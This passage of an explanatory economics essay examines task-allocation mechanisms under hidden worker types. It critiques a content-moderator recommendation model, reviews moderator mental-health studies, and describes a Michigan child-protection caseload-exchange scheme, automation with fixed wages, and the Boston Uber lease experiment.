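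With only two tasks, the platform could also drop the recommendations and publish the two rates. Any gap between −$1 and $5 would then separate fresh workers from tired ones, a wider range than before. Recommendations are more useful when the list of tasks is long. Sanga and Nadendla have this situation in mind when they mention information overload.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Sanga and Nadendla state in their theorem that a worker chooses a suitable task "when" their condition holds, but in their conclusion they call the conditions necessary. With two tasks, only one of them suitable, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because each of the two cases uses only half of it. Suppose the platform recommends moderation to a tired worker when moderation pays $6 and labelling pays $9. The first half of the condition requires the $3 difference in pay to be less than μ, which is $1,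 so the condition fails. The worker still chooses labelling, because it brings $8 after the cost of refusing the recommendation, while moderation brings $1.

With three tasks the condition isn't even sufficient, because it compares the recommended task with each alternative but doesn't compare the alternatives with each other. Suppose moderation pays $8 and labelling $6, as before, and a third task, checking war footage, pays $12 and costs a tired worker $5, the same as moderation. The condition holds when moderation, the recommended task, is compared with either labelling or war footage. But the tired worker would gain $3 from moderation, $5 from labelling and $7 from war footage, and so chooses war footage.

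The window for Δ has neither problem. With two tasks, if every type must choose well after every recommendation, correct sorting requires exactly that Δ lie in this window.

Sanga and Nadendla also don't need their assumption that a task's mismatch cost is no greater than its reward. They argue that workers would otherwise never choose the task and it might miss its deadline. But only the workers it doesn't suit would avoid it, which is the purpose of the scheme. If moderation cost tired workers $50, the window in the example would run from $0 to $49, and fresh workers would still do the moderating.

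### What the platform gains from sorting

Sanga and Nadendla want fresh workers to moderate and tired workers not to, but the platform's payoff in their model doesn't include this aim. The platform receives φ(c) for a finished task whether or not the task suited the worker. If a moderation job is worth $10 to the platform and a labelling job $6, the platform does better when tired workers moderate. The model also doesn't deduct the reward ψ from the platform's payoff, so paying more for moderation costs the platform nothing. With two types and μ at $1, it could recommend moderation to everybody and pay more than $4 extra for it, and the whole pool would moderate.

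The model therefore shows how a designer who cares about workers could set rewards, but not why the platform would adopt them. One possible reason is that exhausted workers make mistakes or leave. Modeling this would require more than one round, and Sanga and Nadendla leave repeated play to future work. Repeated play would also let the platform learn from workers' earlier choices. Bollini and colleagues have since shown that a leader who initially knows nothing about the follower's payoffs, and sees only the follower's choices, can suffer prohibitive losses while learning.

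If the platform took its wage bill into account, it would also face information rent again, because the window fixes only the difference between the two rewards.

### Does the platform need 282 billion calculations?

K tasks can be ranked in K! orders, so with four fatigue levels there are 4·K! types. To find the best recommendation strategy, Sanga and Nadendla merge all the types into a single follower, whose strategy names a task for each type. They then solve a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, for each of the follower's K^Θ strategies, where Θ is the number of types. Two tasks give 8 types and 256 programs, while three give 24 types and about 2.8 × 10¹¹ programs. Sanga and Nadendla conclude that the platform can handle only two tasks, and that even this would require heavy computation with many workers. They call for better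 algorithms.

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that finding the leader's best strategy in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is *NP-hard*. A method that solved every such game quickly could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) still cites the theorem as an obstacle in games with a single follower.

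In the guard and burglar example, the difficulty is that different types of burglar switch gates at different points. Suppose one type expects to find $300 behind the front gate and $100 behind the back gate, and another expects the reverse. A burglar gets nothing at a gate that the guard is covering. If the guard covers the front on a share x of nights and the back on the rest, the first type tries the front gate as long as x is below 3/4, and the second as long as x is below 1/4. The guard has to find one set of probabilities that does well against all types, and the number of combinations of responses to consider grows with the number of gates and types.

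Sanga and Nadendla's platform doesn't have this difficulty. A worker who sees a recommendation to moderate has no reason to care how often the platform recommends labelling. The worker's best response c*(s, θ) depends only on the recommendation and the worker's type. Write u for the platform's payoff and σ(s) for the probability that it recommends task s. Its expected payoff is then

Σₛ σ(s)·U(s), where U(s) = Σ_θ π(θ)·u(s, c*(s, θ)).

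This is an average of the values U(s), weighted by the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest U(s). The platform therefore can't do better than recommending the task with the highest U(s) every time.

To choose a recommendation, the platform has to calculate what each type would gain from each task after each recommendation. With K tasks and Θ types, that takes K²Θ payoffs, which is 32 for two tasks and 216 for three. Ten tasks give about 14.5 million types and 1.5 billion payoffs, which an ordinary computer can handle. Choosing a recommendation is therefore not a hard computational problem, though designing contracts can be when workers' effort is hidden as well as their types.

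With the rewards in the table, for instance, every worker ends up in the suitable task whichever one the platform recommends, but the platform loses λ each time a worker refuses the recommendation. It should therefore recommend moderation if more than half the pool is fresh, and labelling otherwise. The prior affects this choice but not which task each worker ends up doing.

Sanga and Nadendla reject a faster method by Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues because it assumes the follower knows only the mixed strategy, while their worker also sees the recommendation. But the linear programs they use instead make the same assumption, since the constraints compare payoffs averaged over all the platform's possible recommendations.

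The constraint also probably contains a misprint. It should ensure that the chosen task is the best one for the worker, so it should use the worker's payoff, which Sanga and Nadendla write as v. They print u, the platform's payoff. As printed, the program requires the worker to choose the task that is best for the platform, regardless of the harm to a tired moderator. The misprint doesn't affect the theorem on rewards, which they derive from v.

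### What moderators can foresee

Sanga and Nadendla did not test any of this on workers. They note that researchers have little access to data on moderators' fatigue, mainly because of privacy, and they do not estimate mismatch costs or how workers respond to pay. Later research gives some idea of how closely the model resembles a moderator's job.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators after writing to contractors' staff in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who did data labelling or technical support. About 26 per cent of each group of moderators scored above the questionnaire cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For depression, the figures were 48.5 per cent in the international group and 42 per cent in Seattle.

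Of the comparison workers, 31 per cent also scored above the cut-off for depression, and the two Seattle groups did not differ reliably in PTSD or depression on the questionnaires. Clinical interviews found clearer differences, though in small numbers. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, while none of the comparison workers did. Only one moderator met the criteria for current PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues did not assess anyone before they started the job, so the study can't show that moderation caused the illness. The results do suggest that labelling, which has no disutility for a tired worker in the model, isn't always harmless.

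How many hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict their symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues think this may be because employers cap the hours, which left little variation to study. Frequent negative thoughts, stress and a habit of avoiding problems predicted symptoms better. An employer can't easily observe any of these, so it looks reasonable to assume that types are hidden.

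The assumption that workers know their own type is more doubtful. The workshop version of Sanga and Nadendla's paper says only that a worker "may know" it, but the best response in the model depends on the worker knowing it. Suppose moderation will cost a tired worker $5, but the worker expects it to cost $2. With moderation at $8, labelling at $6 and μ at $1, this worker accepts a recommendation to moderate, expecting a payoff of $6, and ends up with $3. Refusing would have brought $5. A tired worker who noticed no fatigue at all would behave like a fresh one, so any pay gap that drew fresh workers into moderation would draw this worker in too. The harm would then depend on how many such workers there were, so the prior would matter again.

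Gauthier and colleagues write that both moderators and employers need to know when a moderator should stop and move to other work. They suggest asking moderators to rate their distress during a shift and showing them the results, without passing individual scores to the employer. This would bring the job closer to the model, since workers would learn their type and the platform would still have only its prior. If employers saw the scores and used them to assign tasks, workers who needed the extra pay for moderation would have a reason to hide their distress.

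The same problem affects the resilience tests and mental health screening that some employers use, because an applicant who needs the job will want to look resilient. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency, mentions both practices.

### What moderators can refuse

The model also assumes that a worker can turn down a task at a modest cost. One expert whom the Aapti Institute interviewed for a GIZ report described moderators who could not skip any item in their queue. At other workplaces in the report, workers who miss targets lose bonuses, and one interviewee described a limit of 50 seconds per task. A lost bonus adds to μ. In the example with fresh and tired workers, a $3 penalty for skipping would be enough to close the window.

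Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They often prioritise the quickest items, so some harmful posts stay up and some harmless ones come down. These moderators have some choice over their work and respond to incentives much as the theory predicts, but a reward for choosing suitable work would have to outweigh their existing incentive to work fast.

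Pay varies widely too. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 79 per cent of the international group earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58 per cent of the Seattle moderators earned $90,000 or more. Living costs explain part of this gap, but the gap could still affect sorting because an extra dollar matters more to someone with little money. If a dollar were worth twice as much to a tired worker as in the example, with the harm and the cost of refusing unchanged, the upper limit on the extra pay would fall from $4 to $2.

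This complicates hazard pay, which the GIZ report raises as a possible subject for regulation. Paying it only to those who moderate widens the pay gap between the tasks and may attract the people whom the work harms most. An employer could avoid this by raising pay equally for both tasks. The report also suggests letting workers withdraw from queues that affect them badly. In the model, this lowers μ, which widens the window at both ends.

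Another approach is to change the material itself. *HateBuffer* (2025) tests a tool that softens the wording of hate speech before moderators read it. Moderators took longer with the tool, and their measured fatigue did not change, although their comments suggested that it could support their well-being. If such a tool did reduce the harm to tired workers, it would also lower the maximum a platform could pay for moderation without attracting them, but mistakes in sorting workers would matter less.

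Outsourcing may weaken the incentive to adopt any of these measures. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports on moderators in Nairobi who reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for the contractor Sama and say the job caused lasting psychological harm. Their legal fight is testing whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed. If it isn't, Meta can leave the harm out of its costs, as the platform in the model does. In a survey of 206 moderators in other places for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 81 per cent said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health. UNI is a federation of trade unions, and the respondents may not be typical.

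Sanga and Nadendla's scheme also needs enough light work for tired people to move to. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says that automated systems made over 97 per cent of the removals (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). In August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. If software takes over the easy cases and the picture labelling as well, the only alternative to a harmful task may be a rest. *HateBuffer* cites a common recommendation of a seven-and-a-half-minute break after every 50 minutes of review. A paid break would fit into the model as a task with a φ of zero, but a platform that looked only one round ahead would never recommend it.

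## Child-protection investigators: matching without changing pay

A moderation platform can pay more for one task than for another. Many public employers can't, because civil service rules fix salaries, but they can still change the work they assign.

*Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024; working paper, revised September 2025) studies the investigators in Michigan who look into reports of child abuse and neglect and decide whether the child should go into foster care. Most cases go to whoever is next on a rota, so over time everyone in an office gets about the same mix. The agency can estimate from its records how accurately each investigator decides each kind of case, but it can't see how burdensome the investigator finds each kind. An investigator's type is therefore a preference between kinds of case, and the only reward the agency can vary is the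 caseload.

Baron and colleagues require that no investigator end up with a caseload they find more burdensome than their current one. Suppose each investigator gets ten cases, five hard and five easy, and a hard case is as much of a burden as three easy ones. If a reform keeps everyone at ten cases but gives the hard ones to the people who are relatively best at them, an investigator who gets ten hard cases goes from the equivalent of 20 easy cases to 30, while a colleague who gets ten easy ones drops to 10. The investigator with the hard cases may well resign, and child-protection agencies are already short of staff.

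### Trading hard cases for easy ones

Under the scheme, each investigator can keep the five hard and five easy cases. They can instead take extra hard cases and drop a set number of easy ones for each, or drop hard cases and take a set number of easy ones for each. The agency sets these two exchange rates separately for each investigator, and the second is never lower than the first.

Let θ be the number of easy cases that burden an investigator as much as one hard case. A caseload of H hard cases and L easy ones is then a workload of θH + L, measured in easy cases. Suppose Investigator A starts with five hard cases and five easy ones, and can either give up 2.5 easy cases for each extra hard one or take on 4 easy cases for each hard one given up. By trading as far as possible, A can end up with seven hard cases and no easy ones, or 25 easy cases and no hard ones.

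| A's value of θ | Workload with 5 hard and 5 easy | Workload with 7 hard | Workload with 25 easy | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 25 | 7 hard |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | 25 | 5 hard and 5 easy |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 25 easy |

A gains by taking on hard cases if θ is below 2.5, and by giving them up if θ is above 4. Since there is no pay to compare, IC requires that each type get the lightest workload by its own measure:

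θH(θ) + L(θ) ≤ θH(θ′) + L(θ′).

This holds because A picks freely from one menu whatever A's type. IR now requires

θH(θ) + L(θ) ≤ 5θ + 5,

which holds because the present caseload is on the menu.

Investigators can still earn an information rent, in the form of a lighter workload. If the agency knew that A's θ was 5, it could demand 30 easy cases instead of the present ten. It gets only 25, so A's rent is five easy cases.

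### How the rates steer people

Investigator B is better with easy cases, so the agency lets B give up only one easy case for each extra hard one, but requires only 2.5 extra easy cases for each hard one given up. B can therefore switch to ten hard cases or an average of 17.5 easy ones. If both investigators have a θ of 2, A moves to hard cases and B keeps the current caseload. If both have a θ of 3, A keeps the current caseload and B moves to easy cases. Investigators with the same preferences choose different work because the agency sets each one's rates according to what that person does well.

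If everyone traded at the same rate, as in an ordinary market, investigators would sort themselves by preference alone and the agency would make no use of its records. A personal rate for each investigator would be better, but a single rate would apply to trades in both directions. Raising A's rate would discourage A from giving up hard cases, but it would also let A shed more easy cases for each extra hard one, so A would run out of easy cases sooner and take on fewer hard ones. With one rate for giving up hard cases and another for taking them on, the agency can discourage the first without limiting the second.

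Setting a rate resembles setting a price. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4 for someone with A's record, and the agency values A handling one hard case as much as 4.5 easy ones. The table shows the average result of three rates for taking on hard cases.

| Easy cases given up per extra hard case | Chance that A accepts | Extra hard cases | Easy cases given up | Agency's net gain, in easy cases |
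|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.25 | 5.00 | 0.63 |

If F(p) is the chance that θ is below the rate p, the net gain is 5F(p)(4.5/p − 1), which in this example is highest at a rate of 3. The 4.5 depends on A's record and on a *shadow price* for each kind of case, which the agency adjusts until every case is taken. Baron and colleagues prove that two rates per investigator are optimal in a large workforce if the distribution of types is regular enough. Otherwise, the agency may need up to four rates because of ironing.

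They also show that investigators who get better at hard cases receive a better rate for taking them on. Without this, investigators might do worse on purpose to get a lighter caseload, since the agency will keep updating its records. But the result covers only small changes in performance. In the large-workforce model, an investigator who is bad enough at both kinds of case gets no cases and keeps the same salary, and the theorem doesn't rule out someone deliberately doing that badly.

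### Why the agency has to ask

Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, one of Baron's co-authors, has shown that the agency generally can't use its records to reassign cases without offering investigators a choice if it must be certain of leaving nobody worse off. The argument, in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (2026), runs roughly as follows. Suppose the agency reassigns cases without asking anyone, and θ could lie anywhere in the same range for every investigator. If they all had the same θ, the total workload would be the same as before, so if nobody's workload rose, nobody's could fall. Each investigator's workload must therefore stay the same whichever value in the range they share. But if someone has more hard cases and fewer easy ones, their workload stays the same at only one value of θ. So nobody's caseload can have changed.

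Offering a choice helps under mild conditions. If every investigator currently does some of each task, the same range of preferences is possible for each of them, the agency is unsure of those preferences, and investigators differ in performance, then the agency can find two investigators and a swap that would reduce errors. It carries out the swap if both agree.

### When the outside option is the present job

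In the two-job example, every worker had the same outside option, and only low-cost workers were tempted to lie. Here the outside option is a workload of 5θ + 5, which varies by type, and investigators may want to either overstate or understate their type.

Suppose the agency set A's rate equal to whatever θ A reported. If θ were 2 and A was moving to hard cases, A would take on 2.5 extra hard cases in place of five easy ones by reporting honestly, but only two by reporting 2.5. If θ were 5 and A was moving to easy cases, A would take on 25 extra easy cases in place of five hard ones by reporting honestly, but only 20 by reporting 4. Investigators would therefore want to overstate the burden of hard cases when taking them on and understate it when giving them up.

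These are the countervailing incentives that arose when low-cost workers had very good alternatives elsewhere, for which Baron and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Tracy Lewis and David Sappington. With a fixed outside option, the designer knows in advance which type will just break even, and rents grow steadily from there. With countervailing incentives, the designer has to work out where IR binds. Baron and colleagues found that it binds for a range of types in the middle, as in Bruno Jullien's 2000 work. At A's rates, everyone with a θ between 2.5 and 4 keeps the present caseload and earns no rent, and rents grow as θ moves away from that range in either direction.

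Because pay can't change, easy cases take the place of payments in the calculation, but nobody can give up more easy cases than they have. A therefore has to stop at seven hard cases, however little A minds them.

### From a large model to a working office

Baron and colleagues first solve a model with a fixed set of cases and enough investigators of each kind that the agency can predict what share will choose each option. The caseloads have to add up to the full set of cases only on average.

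In a real office, the swaps have to balance exactly. Suppose an office has two investigators, A with a θ of 2 and B with a θ of 3. B would like to swap all five hard cases for 12.5 easy ones, but A has only five easy cases. The office therefore moves two hard cases from B to A and five easy cases from A to B. A now has seven hard cases, a workload of 14 instead of 15. B has three hard and ten easy cases, a workload of 19 instead of 20. If B had preferred to keep the original caseload, A would have had to do the same.

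In this version, investigators choose only a direction, and the office decides how far each one moves. If A prefers hard cases at the stated rate, choosing that direction can't make A worse off than now, and choosing the other can't make A better off. Economists call such a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof*, a stronger property than dominant-strategy IC. Valenzuela-Stookey shows how to preserve this property with more than two kinds of task. The office can't offer an investigator two options that would both be improvements, because the investigator would then have to guess which one the office was more likely to carry out. For example, it can't offer two options that both take away court work, because someone who hated court work enough would gain from either.

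Cases arrive one at a time, so the office forecasts how many there will be and sets each investigator a target for each kind of case. Each new case goes to the person who has completed the smallest share of their target for that kind. If A has done two of seven hard cases and B has done one of three, the next hard case goes to A. Forecasts are never exact, so IC and IR hold only approximately, but the approximation improves over a longer period.

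The large model needs a prior for each investigator to find the best rates. A small office that uses the wrong prior will choose worse rates, but with a fixed set of cases the scheme still satisfies IC and IR, and the office can expect to do no worse than under the rota. The version with arriving cases doesn't need a prior. The agency starts with a guess, runs the scheme for a year or so and then improves its rates using the choices people made. So that investigators keep choosing honestly, it should set each one's rates using only the choices of people in other offices.

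### Measuring performance in Michigan

An investigator can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a child who goes into foster care but would have been safe at home, and a *false negative* is a child who stays at home and is maltreated again. The agency can't count false positives, because nobody knows what would have happened to a removed child at home.

Baron and colleagues use the rota to get around this. Let P be the share of an investigator's cases that end in foster care, FN the share that are false negatives, and S the share of children who would suffer maltreatment if left at home. The share of false positives is then P + FN − S. Nobody knows S, but the rota makes it about the same for everyone in an office, so it cancels out when the agency compares two colleagues. Suppose one investigator removes 2 per cent of children and has 9 per cent false negatives, while another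 removes 3 per cent and has 8 per cent false negatives. P + FN is 11 per cent for both, so they have the same share of false positives. The second investigator is better, because the extra removals were all of children in danger.

The data cover 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators between January 2008 and November 2016. They exclude sexual abuse cases and repeat reports, which offices don't assign by rota. About 3 per cent of the investigations led to foster care. Of the children who stayed at home, 16 per cent had a new investigation within six months, which Baron and colleagues use to measure further maltreatment. An algorithm predicted this risk for each child, and the riskiest quarter of cases count as hard.

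Hard cases seem to make investigators more likely to leave. When caseloads varied in risk by chance, a one-standard-deviation increase in an investigator's average case risk raised the rate of leaving by 149 per cent.

Baron and colleagues surveyed Michigan's investigators to find out how much their preferences vary. They got usable answers about trade-offs from 322 investigators, roughly a quarter of those they contacted. On average, respondents would swap one high-risk case for 3.6 low-risk ones, but about 13 per cent chose twelve high-risk cases over twelve low-risk ones.

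### What the simulation found

No office has tried the scheme. Baron and colleagues simulated it 100 times, each time drawing every investigator's type at random from a smoothed version of the survey answers and calculating the resulting caseloads and errors. They used half of each investigator's past cases to design the assignments and the other half to measure the results, so that luck in an investigator's record would not inflate the estimated gains. The table compares the results with an equal split of cases in each county.

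| Outcome | Change when types are hidden | Change if the agency knew every type |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | −13.9% | −39.2% |
| False negatives | −1.5% | −4.3% |
| Foster care placements | −2.6% | −6.6% |
| Total cost of errors | −5.9% | −16.7% |

When investigators' types are hidden, about 1,020 fewer children go into foster care unnecessarily, and about 750 more children who are in danger are placed in care. The agency gets just over a third of the improvement it could achieve if it knew everyone's preferences.

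Small office size also greatly reduces the gains from matching. In the large-workforce model, false positives fall by 28 per cent, twice as much as in offices of realistic size. In the five largest counties, they fall by 23 per cent. Having to assign cases as they arrive makes almost no difference.

Investigators benefit too. For 26 per cent of them, the workload falls by at least 10 per cent. The average workload is equivalent to 562 low-risk cases, and nobody's rises by the equivalent of more than ten. Any increase comes from imperfect forecasts. The reform that fixes only the number of cases would reduce errors further, provided everyone stayed and worked as well as before, but it would make 27 per cent of investigators at least 10 per cent worse off. It would most hurt those who are relatively good with high-risk cases and dislike them. Investigators above the median on both counts would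 be 38 per cent worse off on average.

All these figures depend on what people said about hypothetical caseloads. False positives still fall by about 11 per cent under several other distributions that Baron and colleagues tried, so the result does not depend much on the exact distribution. It depends more on the assumption that preferences and performance are unrelated. If the people who are best with high-risk cases also dislike them most, the gain in the large-workforce model could be a third smaller.

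The simulation also assumes that accuracy stays the same when the mix of cases changes, and that the fortieth high-risk case is no more tiring than the first. An investigator who handles only high-risk cases might become an expert in them or burn out.

Baron and colleagues give a false negative only a quarter of the weight of a false positive. They infer this from the behaviour of the agency, which places far fewer children than are later investigated again. Many people would consider it worse to leave a child in danger than to remove one unnecessarily. Both errors fall in the simulation, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the weight, but a different weight would change the assignments. Their check on the ranking of investigators used weights of 0.12 and 0.5, but not 1, which would treat the two errors as equally bad.

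Other offices may have less to gain because they already do some matching informally. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) describes a survey of 150 caseworkers and 65 supervisors in foster care, where caseworkers take over after a child has been removed. Some supervisors assigned cases by rota, but others matched them to caseworkers' preferences about children's age and location, or to skills such as speaking Spanish.

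### When a machine takes over one of the tasks

Private firms can face the same problem if a union agreement or minimum wage fixes pay. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) studies a firm that can assign each of two tasks to workers or to a machine. The firm can't change wages or raise any worker's workload above a set limit.

When workers' preferences vary little, the tasks are substitutes. Automating one frees workers to do the other, which makes the other cheaper. When preferences vary a lot, automating one task can make the other more expensive.

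Suppose each worker does five units of task A and five of task B. For half the workers, a unit of A is as burdensome as one unit of B, and for the rest it is as burdensome as four. The firm wants as much of A as possible without increasing anyone's burden. It can let each worker choose between keeping their present mix and doing ten units of A and none of B. Only the first group is willing to switch, so the average worker does 7.5 units of A and 2.5 of B.

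If a machine takes over all of task B, workers who find A burdensome can do at most 6.25 units of A without exceeding their old workload. The firm can't ask the others for more, because they would claim to find A burdensome too. The average output of A therefore falls from 7.5 units to 6.25. Apart from its output, task B had been useful to the firm because having to do it discouraged workers from pretending to dislike A.

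If relative costs are spread evenly, the tasks are always substitutes as long as the highest cost is no more than twice the lowest. No distribution guarantees this once the highest cost is more than four times the lowest. The Michigan survey answers appear to be spread more widely than that.

Above this threshold, Valenzuela-Stookey shows that some increases in automation raise the cost of the remaining task and lead the firm to give some groups of workers more of both tasks. Workers also become more valuable to the firm, but their wages are fixed, so they aren't paid more. A firm free to choose how much to automate would often stop before this happens and leave some of task B to people. In some examples the reversal happens even when the firm automates optimally, but whether that is possible whenever preferences vary this much is an open question.

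### Time off from unpleasant work as a reward

An employer who can't change pay can also use assignments to reward effort. In *Task assignment as dynamic incentives*, Ji and Vong (2025) consider a manager who has one unpleasant task to assign each period. The workers are identical, so only their effort is hidden.

In the best rule, a worker who produces a bad result has to do the task again, and one who produces a good result rests until every colleague has also produced one. Ji and Vong prove that if any rule can get everyone to make an effort, this one can.

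Suppose two workers share the task, and the chance of a good result is 80 per cent with effort and 40 per cent without. Shirking raises the chance of having to do the task again by 40 percentage points. For workers who care about the future as much as the present, being off duty instead of on is worth 0.625 of a period's rest, because the two will soon change places. A worker who shirks therefore loses 0.4 × 0.625, or a quarter of a period's rest, on average, and will make an effort only if avoiding it is worth no more than that. With more workers, a good result brings a longer rest, so the incentive is stronger.

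Under this rule, two workers with identical records can expect different workloads, because workers follow a strict order once everyone has had a turn. For a pleasant task the rule works in reverse, and a worker keeps the task until a result is bad.

Investigators in offices like Michigan's differ in skill, so giving them a break from hard cases after good results would often take those cases away from the people who handle them best. The exchange rates reward the same people without taking hard cases away from them, because an investigator who gets better at hard cases can give up more easy ones for each hard case they take on.

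## Gig drivers offered a choice of pay schemes

Nobody has tried the Michigan scheme, so it is unknown whether investigators would choose the caseloads the model predicts. In 2016, economists ran a similar test on Uber drivers in Boston. They let randomly chosen drivers pick between two pay schemes and used Uber's records to estimate which one would have paid each driver more.

In *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) offered Uber drivers in Boston a choice of pay schemes. A driver could keep paying Uber's usual fee, which was 20 or 25 per cent of fares depending on when the driver had joined, or buy a one-week lease and pay a lower fee or none. The lease was a much cheaper version of the taxi arrangement, in which drivers usually paid a fixed amount to lease a medallion, the licence to operate a cab, and kept all their fares. Before Uber arrived, leasing a medallion with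 a car cost around $700 a week. Hall worked for Uber, which presented the offers as a promotion called the Earnings Accelerator.

A driver's type here is mainly how much they will drive next week, which Uber can guess from past weeks but doesn't know. Drivers could keep their existing terms, so the menu satisfied IR. The lease comes close to selling drivers the proceeds of their work for a fixed fee. In the American Economic Association's *What drives drivers?* (2021), Caldwell describes this as one of the most efficient ways to motivate people, but says ride-hailing companies' experiments with it "haven't really caught on".

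### Who should take the lease

Write R for a driver's weekly fares, t₀ for the usual fee, t₁ for the fee under the lease and L for the price of the lease. The driver keeps (1 − t₀)R without the lease and (1 − t₁)R − L with it. The two are equal when

R = L/(t₀ − t₁).

Suppose a driver can avoid a 25 per cent fee by paying $100 for a lease. A driver with $400 of fares keeps $300 either way. With $600 of fares, the driver keeps $450 under the fee and $500 under the lease, and with $200, the driver keeps $150 under the fee and $100 under the lease.

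Some drivers with less than $400 in weekly fares should also switch, because the lease makes each hour of driving pay more. Suppose a driver takes $20 an hour in fares and works 18 hours a week, for a total of $360. Leasing would lose this driver $10 if hours stayed the same. But pay per hour rises by a third, from $15 to $20, and if hours rise by 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, the driver works 7.2 hours more. The driver needs just over $15 to work the first extra hour and the full $20 to work the last, so the gain from each extra hour falls from about $5 to zero. It averages $2.50 an hour, or $18 in total, which leaves the driver $8 better off after subtracting the $10 loss.

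Angrist and colleagues derive the general rule. When the lease removes the whole fee, a driver should take it if

t₀R × [1 + δt₀/(2(1 − t₀))] > L,

where δ is the percentage rise in hours for a 1 per cent rise in pay, which economists call the elasticity of labour supply. The first term is the fee the driver saves, and the bracket adds the gain from extra hours. With a 25 per cent fee and an elasticity of 1.2, the bracket equals 1.2, so the threshold for a $100 lease falls from $400 to $333.

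### What the drivers did

Angrist and colleagues selected 1,600 drivers who had averaged between 5 and 25 hours a week. They left out people who drove more, partly to save money, although those drivers are the most likely to profit from a lease.

The team first offered every driver a week with no fee and no lease. Half were offered the first week and half the next, so each week's drivers could be compared with drivers still paying the fee. Only 1,031 accepted, although they could not lose money by doing so. Uber drivers received many promotional messages, and acceptance fell from 71 to 58 per cent after the team stopped sending reminders midweek. The free week therefore also screened out drivers who ignored the messages.

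The 1,031 drivers then entered two rounds of lease offers, in September and October. In each round, a random 60 per cent received an offer and the rest were the control group. The leases cost from $15 to $165. Some halved the fee, some removed it, and the most generous paid drivers 12.5 per cent on top of their fares. Each message included the break-even point. For example, drivers who could halve a 25 per cent fee for $35 read that they would earn more with the lease if their fares exceeded $280. Drivers could also enter their own figures in a calculator.

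Drivers responded strongly to higher pay, with an estimated elasticity of about 1.2. Those who took the free week drove about 35 per cent more during it, with no sign of a change in the week before or after. Some of the extra hours may have come from other work, such as driving for Lyft, but drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft responded about as much as the others. In any case, only hours on Uber matter for the choice of lease.

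In the lease rounds, the estimate was 1.8. Theory predicts a higher estimate in these rounds because drivers who can easily add hours gain more from leasing, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the gap could be due to chance.

Angrist and colleagues set prices that should have attracted about 60 per cent of drivers. About 45 per cent accepted, according to an earlier working paper, *Uber vs. Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2017). The published version reports 560 accepted offers and 679 refusals.

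The drivers sorted themselves in the predicted direction. Judging by their fares in the week of the offer, 78 per cent of those who took a lease could expect to gain from it, compared with 56 per cent of those who refused. Much of this sorting was by whether they would drive at all. Drivers worked the following week after 92 per cent of acceptances but only 62 per cent of refusals. Leasing had almost no effect on whether drivers worked, so many who refused must have known they might take the week off.

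Sorting was much weaker among those who did drive. The lease would have paid off for 87 per cent of those who refused it, who gave up $115 on average, while those who leased gained $97. Among drivers with longer hours, take-up was also higher in the fee class that needed more fares to break even. Of those on the 20 per cent fee, who needed $550 of fares to break even on a $110 lease, 42 per cent took it, compared with 28 per cent of those on the 25 per cent fee, who needed only $440. The drivers on the lower fee had been with Uber longer, which may have made them more confident about their fares.

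### How much drivers disliked the lease

Angrist and colleagues call this reluctance *lease aversion*, and measure it by finding the price that would explain the drivers' choices. Suppose 45 per cent of drivers accept an offer, and those with the highest fares accept first. The last driver to accept then has higher fares than 55 per cent of the group, and those fares should equal the threshold in the formula. Across the sixteen offers, they were about 1.6 times the threshold.

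A more precise method, which uses each driver's past fares and decision, gives an estimate of 1.4, meaning that drivers behaved as if a $100 lease cost $140. The working paper reported 1.5, which the published version revised.

With lease aversion of 1.4, the fares above which a driver would choose a $100 lease over a 25 per cent fee rise from $333 to $467. Many drivers who refused the lease would therefore have fares well above $333, but a designer who assumed that drivers choose the better-paying option would conclude that all of them had fares below that.

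### Why did they refuse?

Drivers had to pay for the lease even if they fell ill or had to stay at home, and about one in ten who bought one did not drive. The $115 figure therefore makes the lease look better than it was, because it leaves out drivers who refused the lease and stayed at home, and who would have lost its whole price. Even with them included, drivers would have made more money with the lease in 54 per cent of refusals.

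Uncertainty about fares could also have led to mistakes. A driver who underestimates next week's fares may refuse a good lease, and one who overestimates them may accept a bad one. Such errors would make drivers sort less accurately between the schemes and move take-up closer to a half. In the statistical model, which allows for these errors, drivers' own forecasts varied about twice as much as the errors in a forecast based on their records. Fitting their choices still requires lease aversion of 1.4.

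Risk aversion is the usual economic explanation for refusing a gamble with a good average return, but a typical driver would have to be implausibly risk-averse for it to explain these refusals. Without the 25 per cent fee, a driver's weekly earnings vary by a third more. The working paper calculates the risk aversion needed to refuse, using a standard measure on which economists usually place people in the low single digits. For the median driver with $5,000 in wealth, it is about 20. Someone that risk-averse, with the same wealth, would turn down a coin toss that lost them $250 on tails, however large the prize for heads.

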